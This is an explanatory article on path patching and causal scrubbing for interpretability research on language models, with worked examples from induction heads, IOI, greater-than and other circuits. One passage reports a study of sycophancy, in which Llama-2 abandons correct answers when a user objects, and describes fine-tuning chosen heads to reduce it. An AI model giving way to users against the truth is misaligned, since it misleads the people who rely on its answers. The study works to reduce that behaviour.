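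In the full test, the researcher corrupts everything outside the hypothesis, so the output barely changes if the hypothesis is good. This is the opposite of the sender-receiver search, where the researcher corrupts a path that may be important and looks for a large effect.

### One copy of the input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each with a skip connection around it:

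A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

The clean input is called the reference input, x_r, and the corrupted input is called the counterfactual input, x_c. Ordinary patching can test whether f₁ matters at all by replacing its output in the run on x_r with its output on x_c.

A finer claim is that f₁ matters but ignores what f₀ writes. That could happen if f₁ is an attention layer that reads from different directions of the residual stream. Overwriting f₀ can't test this claim, because the output of f₀ also goes straight to the final sum. The network has to be rebuilt as a tree:

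1. Both f₁ and the final sum read A, so make two copies of A, each with its own copy of f₀.
2. Each copy of A reads x twice, once directly and once through f₀, so give each of these four readings its own copy of x.
3. Number the copies. Each path from input to output now starts at an input of its own.

The result is

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Here x₀ goes directly to the output, x₁ passes only through f₀, x₂ passes only through f₁, and x₃ passes through both. When all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. Setting x₃ to x_c and the other three to x_r tests whether f₁ ignores f₀. The toy network from the beginning, with its paths h₁ to h₄, is the special case where f₀ doubles its input and f₁(z) = max(0, z − 1).

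When a hypothesis declares several paths unimportant, they all receive the same x_c, because drawing a new input for each can create states that no real text produces. Suppose three components compute the same function f and a later component averages their outputs. With a shared x_c, the average is f(x_c), an ordinary value, but with three different inputs it mixes three unrelated values, and the rest of the network may behave oddly as a result. Sharing x_c also requires much less computation, since the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

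Sharing also has a more debatable consequence. If f₀(x) is close to −x on the tested inputs, the direct path and the path through f₀ nearly cancel, so the pair passes the test as unimportant even though each path fails it alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this because the hypothesis covers only those inputs.

### How much a hypothesis leaves unexplained

Write G_H(x_r, x_c) for the network in which the paths named by the hypothesis receive x_r and all others receive x_c. The average unexplained effect, AUE, is the mean difference this makes to the output:

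AUE = mean of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

The researcher chooses δ, which may be the absolute difference between two numbers or a distance between two probability distributions. The average total effect, ATE, is the same quantity for the hypothesis that no path matters, so that every path receives x_c. The two give a percentage:

proportion explained = (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

A bad hypothesis can score below zero, because mixing two inputs sometimes disturbs the output more than replacing the input altogether.

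The scores below are for some of the possible hypotheses about the toy network, with 1 as the reference input, 0 as the counterfactual and the absolute difference as δ.

| Paths that keep the clean input | Output | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 100% |
| All except h→m→y | 4 | 80% |
| All except h→a→m→y | 3 | 60% |
| Only h→y and h→a→y | 3 | 60% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

The two hypotheses that score 60% differ by one path, h→m→y, which adds nothing while the other input to the MLP is corrupted. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generally prefer the hypothesis with fewer paths when scores are equal. Applying that rule here would leave out a path that contributes in the intact network.

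### The simple account of induction

Induction heads, which also appear in the IOI circuit, continue sequences that have occurred before. GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability to "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than after "N" alone. Elhage and colleagues proposed a minimal mechanism with two heads, a previous-token head and an induction head. If A is the repeated token and B is the token that followed it the first time, the previous-token head records at B's position that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head's query matches the key at B, so the head attends to B, and the value there copies B into the prediction.

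Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The model adds positional information to queries and keys but not to values, so this information never enters the residual stream. They identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns. For test data, they used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts the model had not seen in training.

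The test used the model's loss as the output and the absolute change in loss as δ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token, so paths that only move probability between wrong tokens don't need to be explained.

The zero point of their scale is the hypothesis that all paths through the two induction heads are unimportant and everything else is important. Under this hypothesis, the loss on a token changes by 0.702 on average. The percentages below therefore measure how much of these two heads' effect a hypothesis explains. The rest of the model stays clean throughout.

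### Same token, second route

Their running example is a song lyric that ends "I missed you so bad I missed you so". At the first "so" the model predicts "much", and at the second it correctly predicts "bad". The first hypothesis makes three claims about what an induction head reads at the second "so":

- Its value depends only on the embedding of "bad", read directly.
- Its query depends only on the embedding of the second "so", read directly.
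- Its key at "bad" depends only on the previous-token head, which may itself read any token up to that point.

For this prompt, the hypothesis contained 15 paths, 13 of them for the key, and explained 28.2% of the effect. The next version also let the induction heads read the relevant token through any of the eight heads in layer 0.

| Hypothesis | Value claim alone | Query claim alone | Key claim alone | All three |
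|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths and previous-token head | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With same-token paths through layer 0 | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

Many layer-0 heads attend partly from a token to itself and write a transformed copy of that token's embedding. The large gains for the value and query show that the induction heads read this copy as well as the original embedding. This result corrects which paths the hypothesis includes more than it corrects the underlying idea, since both paths carry the identity of the same token.

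The claim about keys hardly improved, although it too gained routes through layer 0. The second version had also dropped all tokens before A to make the hypothesis smaller, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inferred that those tokens had been useful.

### Matching more than one token

If "so" appeared several times earlier in the text, matching only "so" doesn't determine which occurrence a head should continue from. Matching "missed you so" would. The third hypothesis therefore lets the query depend on the last three tokens and the key on the three tokens before B. Head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens, probably carries this information. The proportion explained rose from 52.5% to 59.5% for query and key together, and from 48.6% to 55.2% for the full hypothesis. Three tokens was the shortest window that performed well.

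A gain of 7 points is modest, but Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found the same preference for longer matches in a much larger model, Mistral-7B. Oskin measured the attention of all 1,024 heads on passages from novels. A token received 1.71 times the attention usual for its distance when it followed a one-token match, 3.80 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to one-token matches, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones.

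Oskin measured attention patterns without removing any heads, so the results don't show how much the longer match contributes to predictions. The data also suggest that a longer window would not fully explain the heads' behavior. Oskin compared a group of copying heads with a rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching context. When the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the occurrence the heads selected usually shared no preceding token with the current text. It tended to come from the same scene or refer to the same person.

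### A head that also parrots

The hypothesis that scored 55.2% contained every path that induction should need. To find out what was missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fixed a single text, sampled many counterfactual inputs, and recorded for each token whether the patched model's loss was higher or lower than the original's. They call this path patching attribution. Unlike AUE, it keeps the sign of the change in loss.

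One of the texts was an article about the musician Jon Batiste. The patched model did worse on repeated tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport". It did better on the token after the second "Newport". The original model predicted "Folk" there because "Newport Folk" had appeared earlier, but the text continued with "Jazz". A model that is worse at induction is less likely to make that mistake.

The losses on repeated names suggested a second behaviour, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. Head 1.5 seems to raise the predicted probability of tokens that have already occurred, whatever the current token is. It could do this by attending to each earlier token according to how often such tokens repeat in the training data. In another text, it repeatedly attended to "Brazil" and "UFC".

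Parroting requires the head's key to contain the identity of the token it may copy. In the earlier hypotheses, that token could reach the key only through head 0.0, if at all, and head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token. Adding the direct path from the token to the key of head 1.5 and the paths through the other layer-0 heads raised the proportion explained to 73.5%, the largest gain after the first refinement.

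To separate the two behaviours, they also measured the 55.2% hypothesis on tokens where induction tends to help and on uncommon tokens that had occurred before. The unexplained effect was 0.219 in the first group and 0.777 in the second. Divided by the total effects, these figures imply that the hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect where induction helps and 46% on repeated tokens. On the full data the same calculation gives 44%, so repeated tokens stand out by the size of the unexplained effect but not by its share. (The 44% differs from 55.2% probably because this comparison concerns head 1.5 alone.)

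The added paths could also make induction more selective, because a head with information about the token it is about to copy can copy it only when doing so is likely to help. Some of the 18-point gain may come from this selectivity. Testing the final hypothesis separately on the two groups of tokens would help show how much, but the published results don't include that test.

Some heads in larger models also combine jobs. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy concepts, and reports a few heads that seem to do both in each model it examined, including Llama-3-8B. Oskin sorted attention in Mistral-7B into twelve kinds of operation. Excluding attention to sinks (tokens that only absorb spare attention), the median head's most frequent operation accounted for 23% of its attention.

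### A related test of the same mechanism

In a forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the AI safety group Redwood Research reports similar experiments on what appears to be the same small model, with the same head labels. They looked only at predictions made from tokens after which induction often helps, and measured how much of the average loss each hypothesis recovered. The simple account recovered 35%. Allowing for the average attention of layer-0 heads to the current and previous token raised this to 62%, and widening the window to three tokens raised it to 76%.

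The next gap came from layer-0 heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the text examined, one of them attends from "Democratic" to each previous "Democratic". At layer 0, copies of a token have the same embedding at every position, and the value vectors contain no positional information, so the head writes almost the same output as if it attended only to the current token. The experiment had replaced the head's attention weights with those from another text, where the copies were in different places, which caused a loss that had little to do with induction. After correcting for this, the hypothesis recovered 86%.

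The percentages aren't comparable with the 28.2% and 73.5% from path patching, because averaging the loss lets increases on some tokens offset decreases on others, and the selected tokens are more favourable to the theory. Even so, both studies found that the simple account explains about a third of the effect or less, and that much of the rest comes from extra routes through layer 0 and from longer matches.

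### Changing a number or destroying it

The choice of replacement also affects which paths seem to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 tends to complete the range with a number somewhat larger than N, often a round one.

For each head, they replaced its output with its output on a prompt containing a different number, added Gaussian noise to the number's embedding as Meng and colleagues did in their tracing experiments, or set the head's output to zero. They measured the change in the next-token distribution by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In GPT-2 small, adding noise made more heads look important than using a prompt with a different number did.

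Heads 5.6 and 6.1 illustrate why. The last column in this table counts only the changes among numerical continuations.

| Head | Replacement | Probability of a number | KL, all tokens | KL, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 88.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5.6 | Noise | 82.5% | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| 5.6 | Another number | 88.0% | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 6.1 | Noise | 83.9% | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| 6.1 | Another number | 88.3% | 0.003 | 0.002 |

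Noise makes the model less likely to write a number, while another number leaves that probability unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that the two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, but do little to identify which number it is. This fits head 6.1 better than head 5.6, where a different number changes the distribution over numerical continuations slightly more than noise does. Head 5.6 may therefore also carry a little information about the value.

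As in the tests of the IOI circuit, the choice of replacement partly defines the task. Patching in another number tests how GPT-2 chooses an upper limit, but testing how it recognises a range requires prompts without a number. Noise tests both without separating them, and it may also produce an embedding unlike any the model has seen.

Zeroing a head raises a similar problem, because later heads may never have received a zero from it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined zeroing heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task similar to induction. It concludes that even a clear drop in performance is weak evidence without matched controls, such as zeroing random heads or others in the same layer, on data not used to select the head. An unchanged score can be equally misleading if accuracy is already too low to fall further.

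Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used the scores to build a hypothesis automatically, adding heads in order of their individual effect. Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8%, and eight of the 144 recovered 98.0%. They describe this greedy method as a starting point, since heads that matter only in combination can rank low.

### Sufficient paths and missing voters

A hypothesis can explain 98% of the effect and still miss many of the components that contribute to it. Suppose that five identical components vote on an answer and the majority wins. Any three of them determine the result, so a hypothesis that names three has an AUE of zero, whatever the other two receive. Naming all five gives the same score but adds paths, so researchers, who usually prefer small hypotheses, would reject the larger one. The proportion explained measures whether a set of paths is sufficient. A complete set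 would also include the other two components. Wang and colleagues tested completeness separately for the IOI circuit.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use logic gates to describe the problem. To reproduce a model's output with as few connections as possible, a circuit needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. Search methods that use only noising therefore tend to leave out backup routes, and which ones they leave out can depend on chance. Chen and colleagues combined noising with restoration in three existing search methods. On IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the resulting circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. Repeated searches also agreed more closely. Faithfulness was about the same, so a test of sufficiency alone would not have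 revealed the improvement.

Even the combined method would miss the five-way vote if it tested components one at a time, because corrupting one voter in a clean run changes nothing, and neither does restoring one in a corrupted run. A search that makes its changes cumulatively would find three voters in either direction, but it would find the same three both times if it tested the voters in the same order.

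### Errors that cancel, and inputs nobody tried

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a false hypothesis gets a perfect score. The task is to say whether two random bits differ. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. The test replaces the first bit at random, and the model is still wrong half the time. The average loss is unchanged, so the hypothesis scores full recovery, although the model never uses the second bit. A second example in the post produces the same error with a model that performs better than chance.

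AUE detects this mistake because it takes the absolute change on each input before averaging. The replacement changes the loss by 1 in half the cases, as often as replacing both bits would, so the proportion explained is 0%. The faithfulness score for the IOI circuit compares two averages, so opposite changes on different inputs can cancel out.

An average can't rule out large failures on rare inputs, and a small sample may contain no such inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats patching scores as estimates of an average over stated inputs and interventions, and gives error bounds for them. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound requires about 4,600 tests to estimate the average to within 0.02 at 95% confidence. With 100 tests, the number of prompt pairs in the number-range experiment, the margin of error is about 0.14. KL divergence has no upper limit,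 so this bound doesn't apply to it directly.

The claim covers only the inputs sampled, even if more tests are run on them. Paths whose effects cancel out in web text may not cancel out in computer code, and a path that has no effect on any tested prompt may have one on other prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest reporting the largest unexplained effect instead of the mean when rare failures matter most.

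### Claims about what a component represents

Path patching tests only which routes matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) generalises it to also test what those routes carry. To use it, researchers must also specify, as part of their hypothesis, which feature of the input each important component represents.

In the introductory example, the input is a list of numbers. Component A is supposed to check whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D reports whether either check succeeded. If that is right, A's output on the list 5, 6, 7 can be exchanged for its output on 8, 0, 4, since the first number is greater than 3 in both. The test proceeds backwards from the output:

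1. Choose an input at random.
2. For each important component, pick a random input on which its supposed feature has the same value, and use that input to compute the component's output.
3. Repeat step 2 for the components that feed into it, choosing new inputs each time.
4. Give the unimportant inputs of a component values from one further random input, which they share.
5. Compare the average performance with that of the intact model.

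Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claims about features. Each path patching test needs only two inputs, while a scrubbing run can combine dozens. Redwood Research used scrubbing to test hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Testing the most detailed hypothesis took up to 51 inputs in one run and recovered 72% of performance, while two less specific versions recovered 88% and 84%.

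Most of the induction experiments in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* make no claims about features, so they are close to path patching, but the last one does make such a claim. The previous-token head sometimes attends to tokens other than the previous one, for example around quotation marks and after "a" or "an". The hypothesis therefore divides positions into typical and atypical ones and allows swapping the head's attention only between positions of the same kind. This raised the recovered loss from 86% to 89%.

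Scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, and it has nothing to exchange if no other input shares the required feature. Its percentage scores are also hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, so 73.5% for induction would look ordinary. But a few months after publishing the method, one of its authors wrote that they no longer knew whether such numbers meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. They proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest the same use for AUE, but did not test whether a lower value helps.

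## Path patching on other tasks and larger models

Researchers can test whether a circuit is useful beyond the prompts they used to find it by checking whether it helps predict how the model handles another task or responds to a new intervention. This is harder than scoring well on the original prompts, which doesn't show wider usefulness. Two early studies examined whether circuits help in this way, and one also extended path patching to MLPs.

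### Comparing two years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. They summed the probabilities of all such numbers and subtracted the probabilities of the other two-digit numbers. The mean difference over 10,000 prompts was 81.7%.

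The corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the start year with 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, which pushes the model towards specific wrong answers. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so the test isolates the comparison.

Hanna and colleagues treated the 12 MLPs as separate components, alongside the 144 heads, whereas Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute. Hanna and colleagues' direct path from MLP 10 to the output therefore excludes any change in MLP 11. At the last position, MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects.

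They then used each of these MLPs as a receiver. To find out which components MLP 10 depends on, they patched two paths from an earlier component at once, one through MLP 10 to the output and one through MLP 10 and then MLP 11. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 9 also relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. These heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position, where the MLPs raise the probability of later years.

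Treating MLPs as separate components also shows how each one acts.

| MLP | Performance lost when its direct path is patched | Performance lost when its paths through later MLPs are patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 affects the output mainly through the other MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly writes to the output directly. A search that let MLPs recompute would merge the two columns.

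To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran its paths on the real prompt and all other paths on the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%, which means the model gave more probability to years that were too early than to correct ones.

The circuit also worked on some new wordings. It kept 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of rising years it kept only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

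Given the prompt "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should complete the year with a number smaller than 32. It still predicts larger ones, and Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit to do so. The circuit therefore accounts for an error the model already makes. This is useful, but less demanding than predicting the effect of an intervention.

### Using one circuit to repair another

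Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick made such a prediction in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They found much the same IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium as in GPT-2 small, then ran path patching on a second task. The prompt lists coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. After one solved example, the model always answered with one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

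The colour circuit detects a repeated word and copies the answer much as the IOI circuit does. Between these steps, it uses "content gatherer" heads to pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about, whereas the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from a wrong answer. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherer heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

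The most important 2% of heads at each stage make up 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of these (78%) are important in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and one negative mover are important only in IOI, and three content gatherers are important only in the colour task.

The overlap alone is modest evidence, because it depends on the cut-off and the same head could do different jobs in different tasks. But the missing IOI heads motivated an experiment. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task but attended to all the colours, including the right one. If they work as they do in IOI, making them attend to the wrong colours should reduce the mover heads' attention to those colours.

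Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

This is stronger evidence for the IOI paths than a good fit to the IOI task. A faithfulness score tests a circuit on the same kind of prompt used to select its heads, so a good score partly reflects that selection. Here the prediction came from the IOI task and could have failed on the other task. It also specified a mechanism. On prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

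The 93.7% overstates the support for the paths, though. A negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers would help even if the rest of the account were false. The 81.5% is better evidence, and a control that forced other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would make it more convincing. The experimenters also needed the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the intervention can test an explanation but can't be used to fix the model in practice.

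### Shared heads and shared functions

Some pairs of tasks overlap less. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found 18 components for the greater-than task, three of which also appear in the IOI circuit and four in the colour circuit.

Overlap may also shrink as models grow. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output, the IOI and colour tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But ten heads are less than 1% of GPT-2 XL's 1,200, so this comparison is stricter than the one for the smaller model. Half of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as movers or negative movers in the colour task, though they were not among its ten most important heads.

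Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found the same separation between which heads a group contains and what the group does in CodeLlama-13B. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then add an object to one of them. They used path patching to trace one circuit for the objects in the description and another for the added objects, each with four groups of heads. The circuits shared the most heads in the group that finally promotes the right object. They shared few in the group that first links an object to its box, yet exchanging that group's activations between the circuits preserved the right answers best.

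A count of shared heads can therefore miss reuse, as well as heads that serve many tasks but appear in only one published circuit. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that attend to list items that meet a condition, across a range of tasks. That study patched the queries of individual heads and did not trace paths.

### Choosing which heads to train

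Researchers can also use path patching to decide which parts of a model to change. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions. The researchers measured each head's direct effect on whether the model apologized or stood by its answer, then trained only the 64 most important heads.

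After training, the model kept its answer 71.92% of the time, compared with 61.55% after training the whole network. Its scores on general tasks also fell less. But training 64 randomly chosen heads gave 60.11% on average, with a standard deviation of 7.37 over five repetitions. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from training a small number of heads, regardless of which ones, and the rest came from choosing them by path patching.

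*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tested the selection more directly. It ranked 576 heads by path patching, then compared zeroing the top 32 with zeroing 32 random heads. With the top 32 zeroed, 43% of answers were sycophantic, compared with 59% for the random heads. The ranking does identify heads that matter for the behaviour, even if training can succeed without them.

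### How many runs a search takes

With the standard algorithm, scanning all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for direct effects on the final state takes 146 runs, two to store the clean and corrupted outputs and one for each head. (A run here means a forward pass over the whole set of prompts.)

Receivers inside the model cost more, because the rest of the network has to respond to each change. One run per sender can record the inputs of all later receivers at once, but each pair of sender and receiver then needs a run of its own. For L layers with H heads each, the number of pairs in different layers is

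H² · L(L − 1) / 2

which is 9,504 for GPT-2 small. Longer chains are far more numerous. A chain can include one head or none from each layer, so there are (H + 1)^L possibilities, including the route that uses no head.

The table compares GPT-2 small with a model that has 80 layers of 64 heads, a typical layout for 70 billion parameters.

| Search | GPT-2 small | 80 layers of 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
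| Runs for all heads to the final state | 146 | 5,122 |
| Runs for all pairs of heads | 9,638 | 12.9 million |
| Possible chains of heads | 23 trillion | a 146-digit number |

These figures leave out MLPs and token positions, and treating queries, keys and values as separate receivers almost triples the figures in the second row. Each run of the larger model also takes roughly 600 times as much computation as a run of GPT-2 small, so testing all its pairs would take about 800,000 times as much.

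Wang and colleagues avoided most of this by working backwards from the output and keeping only a few receivers at each step. This takes a small multiple of the compute in the first row. The risk is that leaving out a head at one step also removes everything upstream of it from the search.

### Pruning before patching

Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by discarding heads before the search begins. It uses FLAP, a pruning method developed to shrink models, which scores heads by their weights and typical activations. Scoring takes only a few runs, but FLAP often discards heads that become active only for a particular task, such as induction heads.

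Andersen and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version that scores weights by how much their input changes between the clean and corrupted prompts:

importance = |W| · ‖X(clean) − X(corrupted)‖

Here W is a weight and X is the activation it multiplies. A head that behaves the same on both prompts scores close to zero. But some of these heads are necessary for the task, and the original version tends to keep them, so APP combines the two versions.

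1. Prune the model with ordinary FLAP, stopping just before performance drops sharply.
2. Do the same with the contrastive version.
3. Keep every head that survived either round.
4. Run path patching backwards from the output on these heads only, adding those whose effect stands out from the average by a set number of standard deviations.

APP was tested on five tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Pruning removed between 56% and 74% of the heads, and path patching then needed between 2.45 and 14.87 times less computation than on the full model. Computation can fall by a larger fraction than the number of heads because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of heads, so keeping a quarter of the heads leaves about a sixteenth of the pairs.

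The circuits often differed from those found by the full search, as the IOI results show. "Recovered" is the share of the logit difference that remains when all heads outside the circuit take their corrupted values.

| Model | Full search: heads | Full search: recovered | APP: heads | APP: recovered | Full-search heads that APP found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 | 97% | 19 | 82% | 86% |
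| GPT-2 Large | 193 | 93% | 92 | 68% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62 | 76% | 36 | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 121 | 61% | 137 | 62% | 74% |

Averaged over all tasks and models, APP found 64% of the heads in the full-search circuits. The full search is an imperfect standard, since in Qwen2.5-0.5B a circuit with little more than half as many heads performs equally well. But in GPT-2 Large, APP clearly missed important heads. Path patching can't recover a head once pruning has removed it.

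APP also searches only attention heads. One of its five tasks is greater-than, where Hanna and colleagues found that MLPs perform the comparison. A heads-only circuit can score well on this task because the MLPs keep working, but it omits the components that compute the answer.

### Scoring whole paths

*IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores complete routes from the input to the output. Standard path patching lets a change spread after it reaches the receiver, but IPE keeps it on the chosen path.

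Suppose the path runs from the input through components a and b to the output. IPE computes the change in a's output when a receives a corrupted input, then passes only that change to b:

Δa = a(x′) − a(x)

Δb = b(x_b + Δa) − b(x_b)

Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted inputs of a, and x_b is the clean input of b. The last change is added to the clean final state, and the score is the resulting change in the answer. A second version removes the contribution at the start of the path instead of replacing it. Computing a score requires rerunning only the components on the path, not the full model.

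For the path h→a→m→y in the toy network, this gives a loss of 2, the same as corrupting that path alone in the clean run.

Brunello and colleagues can't score every path either, so they search backwards from the output. They start with single components that write to it, extend each partial path one component at a time, and drop any path whose effect falls below a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends, which can fail if two upstream routes push a component in opposite directions. Their combined effect may be close to zero, so the search would stop there and miss both.

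In GPT-2 small, the version that removes contributions found 97.5% of the components in the published IOI circuit, excluding the negative name movers, and 47.6% of the connections. These figures don't measure how many unrelated components it also included, and lowering the threshold always admits more.

They also entered IPE in the MIB benchmark. One of its measures is the distance between the circuit's performance and the model's, where zero means a perfect match.

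| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPE with corrupted inputs | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Exact patching of single connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each connection, it multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient of the final score with respect to the receiver's input. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly. In the toy network, it correctly gives a loss of 2 for corrupting the connection a→m in the clean run. For restoring that connection in the corrupted run, it gives 0 instead of 1, because the MLP is below its threshold and its gradient is zero.

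IPE does about as well as exact patching of single connections in GPT-2 small but falls well behind the shortcut in Qwen2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE found too few connections in Qwen2.5 because the model has more layers and so many more candidate paths. Lowering the threshold would help, but the number of paths grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

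The benchmark is also a poor test of what IPE adds. It ranks individual connections, so Brunello and colleagues had to score each connection by summing the scores of all the paths that contain it. This discards information about which connections work together, and capturing that information is the main reason for scoring whole paths.

### Patching without freezing

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) use the term "path patching" for a test with a different purpose. They study prompts that list facts and rules, from which the model writes out a chain of inferences. At each step, the model has to choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. They look for the heads behind these decisions in five models, the largest being Qwen3-30B-A3B.

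For each pair of important heads, they ran the clean prompt with the sender's output corrupted and let everything after it respond. They then took the receiver's altered output, inserted only that into a second clean run, and measured the damage:

score = [D(clean) − D(patched)] / [D(clean) − D(corrupted)]

where D is the logit difference between the clean and the corrupted answer. The score is averaged over prompts.

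The first of these runs freezes no other component, so the sender can influence the receiver through any heads and MLPs between them. In the toy network, suppose h is the sender and m is the receiver. When h changes to 0 and a is free to respond, m falls from 2 to 0, and inserting that value of m into the clean run lowers y by 2. When a is frozen at its clean value, m falls only to 1, and y falls by 1. The same sender and receiver therefore score 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

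Nguyen and colleagues call their score a total effect and state that it does not establish direct communication between two heads. An arrow in their diagrams means that the receiver's contribution depends on the sender, possibly through other heads. A total effect can be more useful than a direct one for predicting what would happen if a head failed, but it doesn't identify the route the information takes.

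How much the difference matters depends on how many layers separate the two heads. One of their arrows in Llama-3.1-8B runs from a head in layer 12 to one in layer 13. No other head can relay that change, so freezing heads would make no difference. Another arrow runs from layer 10 to layer 14, and the 96 heads in the layers between could relay the change.

The score also favours pairs whose receiver strongly affects the answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found a related problem in Gemma-2-2b. It studied cases where a misleading cue had changed the model's answer, and tested whether "reader" heads, which attend to the cue, act through a set of later "writer" heads. Patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10 of these changes, but only 3 when the writers were frozen. The writers pass on the effects of other heads too, so a strong effect through them doesn't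 show that they respond specifically to the readers.

The reasoning study has stronger evidence for the heads it identified than for the paths it traced. Removing about 3% of heads, chosen for their roles in the three decisions, reduced the accuracy of individual inference steps to nearly zero on the synthetic problems. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers reduced accuracy far less.

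### Path patching at 70 billion parameters

Researchers have applied exact path patching to models of this size, but only for short paths. Chen, Huang and colleagues used heads' direct effects on the output to choose 192 heads to train in Llama-2-70B. This kind of search takes the least computation. If every other component is frozen, the change in the final state is the difference between the head's two stored outputs, so the experimenter doesn't need a separate run for each head.

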